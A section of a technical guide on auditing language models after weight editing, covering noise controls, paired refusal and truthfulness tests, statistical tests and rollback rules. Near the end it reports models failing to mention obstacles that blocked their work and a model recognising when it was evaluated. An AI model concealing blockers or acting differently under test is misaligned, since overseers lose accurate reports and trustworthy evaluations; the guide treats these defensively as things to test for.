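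A rehearsal should apply the same edits in at least three orders, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute the same change whenever they receive the same edits in the same order. Anand points out that repeating such a run without shuffling makes the method look perfectly reproducible while measuring nothing. Three orders can still miss a collapse. If 63% of all possible orders led to one, three random orders would all avoid it about 5% of the time (0.37³).

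As in Anand's experiment, the maintainer tests the edited models at every checkpoint alongside two controls, the unedited model and a copy with random noise of the same norm as the edits added to its weights. If the edits affect perplexity or MMLU scores but the noise barely does, the maintainer should also test stronger noise that does about as much general damage as the edits.

The noise control stops being informative once the edited model has collapsed. When aggressive LoRA made Mistral's weights explode, noise of the same size destroyed the model too.

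The noise controls help the maintainer choose a remedy, but they shouldn't decide whether a model passes, because a harmful change is unacceptable even if noise would also have caused it. If noise does as much harm as the edits, limiting the size of the weight changes may be enough. If noise does much less, the harm depends on the direction of the changes, and a different editing method is more promising.

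### Four layers of tests

The audit starts with a check for collapse that takes little compute and should run after every 50 edits or every batch, as well as at the main checkpoints. The maintainer measures the norm of each edited matrix and perplexity on ordinary text, and has the model answer a few hundred MMLU and GSM8K questions in writing. The maintainer also reads about 20 answers to check for repetition and empty output. If the model fails, the other tests are unnecessary.

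The second layer is a paired battery of tests that uses the same prompts on both models for every trait in the table. The auditor records each answer separately and counts flips in both directions. Each answer to a harmful request is labeled as refusal, compliance or broken text. Broken text gets its own label because the classifier in Dong and colleagues' tests counted it as safe.

The audit should use free-text answers for truthfulness and persona prompts because multiple-choice and yes/no scores missed changes in earlier experiments. Persona vectors can add a second measurement, but a shift in activations should count as a side effect only if the written answers change too.

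The third layer is Pope and colleagues' blind comparison of free-form answers. All answers to a given prompt must go either to the model that proposes differences or to the one that tests them. Otherwise, both models could receive nearly identical answers, which would make a proposed difference look more general than it is.

The number of ratings determines how weak a difference the comparison can find. Pope and colleagues give this approximate formula:

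N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (3Δ²)

N is the number of ratings per statement, and Δ is how far the AUC lies above 0.5. The two z values depend on the significance level and on the chance of detecting a real difference. With 135 statements, a strict significance level and an 80% chance of detection, detecting an AUC of 0.62 requires 412 ratings per statement, about twice as many as the researchers used for the edited model. Detecting an AUC of 0.58, about the level of some of their statements on ethics, would require about 930. Testing only ten statements would reduce that to about 610. A maintainer who worries mainly about ethics should therefore test a few narrow statements, each making a single claim, and collect many ratings for each.

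The output can be long, so Pope and colleagues also shorten it. The judge rates one shared set of answers against every confirmed statement, and a program groups the statements whose ratings rise and fall together. The program then picks one statement from each group, up to eight in total. The maintainer can read these in a few minutes and check them against actual answers. The comparison should also include a model with norm-matched noise.

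The last layer pairs an adaptive search for failures, like Ko and colleagues', with a separate random sample of harmless requests, ideally from real users, to estimate how common failures are. Failures found by the search can be added to the battery at the next checkpoint, but they must never count toward the estimated rate.

Model diffing can suggest where to search. If the average difference in activations points to Albania, for example, the tester can write prompts about travel, history and film and see whether Albania appears in the answers. Finding no readable difference shouldn't count as a pass.

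### Testing for a loss

Suppose both models answer the same 500 prompts, and 30 answers change from right to wrong while 10 change from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose answers changed. If editing made neither direction more likely, the 40 flips would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10

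A value this high would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.002. If accuracy fell from 70% to 66% and the tester ignored the pairing, treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of 500 prompts, the probability would be about 0.17 and the loss would look like noise.

McNemar's test detects only a net change, so its statistic is zero in the earlier example with 60 flips in each direction. The audit should therefore also report the total number of flips, alongside the number that occur when the unedited model answers the same questions twice.

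### Testing for the absence of a loss

A small test can miss a large loss, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is unharmed. In equivalence testing, the tester assumes that the change exceeds the limit and passes the model only if the data rule that out. The tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks that all of it lies within the limits, which tests each side at the 5% level. For traits where only a loss matters, only the upper end of the interval for the loss has to be below the limit.

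For paired answers, the loss is (b − c) / N, where N is now the number of prompts, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Three invented results show how this works with a limit of 3 points:

| Prompts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss (points) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 10 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | Pass |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Unresolved |
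| 500 | 30 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 to 6.1 | Unresolved |

In the second row, McNemar's test finds no significant change, but the loss could still be above 3 points. In the third row, the loss is clearly real, but it could be smaller than the limit. A trait fails outright only if the whole interval lies beyond the limit.

AURC and calibration error aren't simple counts, so their intervals need a different method, and the tester can use the bootstrap. The tester draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change between the two models. After a few thousand draws, the middle 90% of the results gives the interval.

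Tests with too few prompts will block unharmed models. If 8% of answers flip without any real loss, a model tested on 500 prompts has about a 77% chance of passing a 3-point limit. The battery has seven traits with such a limit, so an unharmed model would pass all seven only about 16% of the time if the results were independent. With 1,100 prompts per trait, the chance of passing rises to 97% for one trait and 81% for all seven. The maintainer should use about 1,100 prompts per trait where possible, although TruthfulQA has only 817.

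Detecting rare failures takes even larger samples. If a model answers 500 random requests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million requests. A model with that rate would pass all 500 about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰). When no request fails, dividing 3 by the number of requests gives approximately this rate, so showing that the true rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures.

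### Checking many traits, many times

If editing changed nothing, twenty independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the p-value for the result with 30 and 10 flips is just below that. With 20 tests at each of four checkpoints, the threshold drops to about 0.0006, and the same result no longer meets it.

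The maintainer doesn't have to divide the 5% equally, but should choose the split in advance. Harm is most likely after many edits, so it would be reasonable to allow 0.5% after 1 edit, 0.5% after 10, 1% after 100, and 3% after 1,000.

A model in use may have no final checkpoint. Pope and colleagues used the SAFFRON method to keep a running list of confirmed differences as new ones arrived. SAFFRON starts with an allowance for false discoveries and allocates part of it to tests that look promising, while using the p-values to estimate how many of the tested differences are not real. For a single batch of open-ended statements, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction is enough, because a few false leads do little harm if someone checks them.

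Alarms need these corrections but passes don't, because a model passes only if it stays within every limit. If one trait is really beyond its limit, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that trait's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing the whole battery, however many traits are tested. Retesting does make a false pass more likely, because a maintainer who keeps drawing new prompts until the model passes will eventually approve a harmful model. If the plan allows a second set of prompts for unresolved traits, each round should use a 2.5% significance level.

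### Comparing whole sets of answers

A two-sample test asks whether two collections of text could have come from the same source, without naming any trait. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses this approach to check whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises. Its tests are based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar texts are within each collection and between the two:

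MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose pairs of answers have an average similarity of 0.50 when both come from the original model, 0.54 when both come from the edited model, and 0.46 when one comes from each. The difference between the models is then 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.12. To check whether this could be chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the labels that show which model gave each answer and counts how often the difference is at least 0.12.

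A significant result means little by itself for an edited model, because the weights have changed and a large enough sample will almost always reveal some difference. It's more useful to calculate the discrepancy for each group of prompts and compare it with the discrepancy for norm-matched noise. Groups well above the noise level are good candidates for the open-ended comparison. A maintainer who has both sets of weights can also use total variation to compare the models' token probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on which tokens were sampled.

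### When to continue, roll back or stop editing

The rule for acting on the results should also be in place before the run starts:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The collapse check fails | Reload the last sound checkpoint and change the editor, its settings or the batch size |
| All traits pass | Continue to the next checkpoint |
| A trait is unresolved | Pause and use the second set of prompts; if it is still unresolved, treat it as a failure |
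| A trait fails | Reload the last checkpoint that passed |
| The same trait fails in two orders or with two editors | Stop editing the weights and use retrieval or retraining |
| The search finds a severe failure | Pause and estimate its rate with random prompts on that topic |

Rolling back means loading saved weights. A second edit that restores the old answer isn't a substitute, because it changes the weights again and may leave the side effects in place.

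Retrieval is the better replacement when facts change often, but it should run on the original model, because a model that fails the document test is poorly suited to retrieval. In Anand's retrieval test, a model that had collapsed after AlphaEdit edits answered 2.9% of questions correctly.

Retraining or further fine-tuning suits questions that chain several new facts together, which retrieval handled badly in Thede and colleagues' experiments. It may also be necessary when someone has asked for information to be removed, since retrieval leaves the old knowledge in the weights. A fine-tuned model needs the same audit, because even gentle LoRA fine-tuning caused harm.

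### Cost

At Pope and colleagues' prices, an open-ended comparison with 200 proposed differences costs about $20. A rehearsal with three edit orders and four checkpoints produces 12 edited models. With a noise control at each checkpoint and one comparison of the unedited model with itself, the total is 17 comparisons, which cost about $340.

Judging the paired battery costs less. Its tests of refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness, persona and nearby harmless questions produce about 5,200 written answers per model. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper current model, as $2 per million input tokens. If each judgment takes 500 input tokens and returns a one-word verdict, judging costs about $5 per model, or $90 for all 17. The total for outside models would be around $430, not counting the search.

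The maintainer also needs computing time. Three runs of 1,000 edits would take about five hours at the speed Ma and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit. The open-ended comparison needs up to 24,000 answers per model if each of the 200 statements has 200 ratings. Generating them would take about an hour and a half per model at the speed Li and colleagues ran GSM8K, or a little over a day for the whole rehearsal. Writing the prompts and reading the answers would probably take longer than the computing.

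This much work is hard to justify for ten edits to a hobby project, where the collapse check and a small paired battery may be enough. A company that edits a model every week could run the full rehearsal once for each combination of model and editor, then audit only the real run. A maintainer who only needs to decide whether to release the model could reasonably skip the noise controls.

### How developers test new versions

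Large AI companies already run broad tests when they release a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over all the alignment tests could have hidden this specific change. The result isn't evidence about the effects of editing, because GPT-6.2 is a new model version and not an edited copy of GPT-6.

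OpenAI could see the change because it had a test for that behavior. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has a section called "Blocker Deception", as does its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two other models. The second document also has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), false statements, health, and whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings. A maintainer of edited models can likewise keep many narrow tests and repeat them for every version.

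Steady scores can still be misleading if a model recognizes that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was under evaluation. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. This argument is about frontier models, and a small edited model may be worse at recognizing tests. The risk is still a reason to include real user requests in the random sample, since they look less like a test.

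The system card also reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks fall. A repair like this can have side effects, such as making the model refuse harmless requests. After any repair to an edited model, the maintainer should rerun the whole battery, not only the test that failed.

### Judge errors and missing prompts

Much of the audit depends on language models as judges, and their random mistakes make real changes look smaller. If a judge mislabels 20% of refusals as compliance and 20% of compliant answers as refusals, a true 5-point loss in refusal appears as a loss of 3 points (5 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)). This reduces false alarms but also makes it easier for a harmful model to pass.

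The maintainer should therefore label about 200 answers from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them, and use the judge's error rates on these answers to correct the results. Both models need their own sample because the judge may make different mistakes on each, for example by counting an edited model's broken text as a refusal. A second judge can check part of the open-ended comparison. Rating a tenth of the 40,000 answers again with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $3.

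Dependence on the prompts is harder to fix. As the comparison with the Harry Potter model showed, a clean result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Pope and colleagues suggest choosing new prompts adaptively, by moving toward topics where the two models differ most. This would help find narrow side effects, but the tester would then need fresh prompts on the same topics to measure their size, because prompts chosen for unusually large differences tend to exaggerate that size.

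Comparing one checkpoint with the next still requires a fixed set of prompts. The maintainer can keep that set private, so that nobody tunes an editor to it, and add new prompts from user complaints and the adaptive search. Where users have given permission, the random sample should also include whole conversations, with the edited model writing the next reply at several points.
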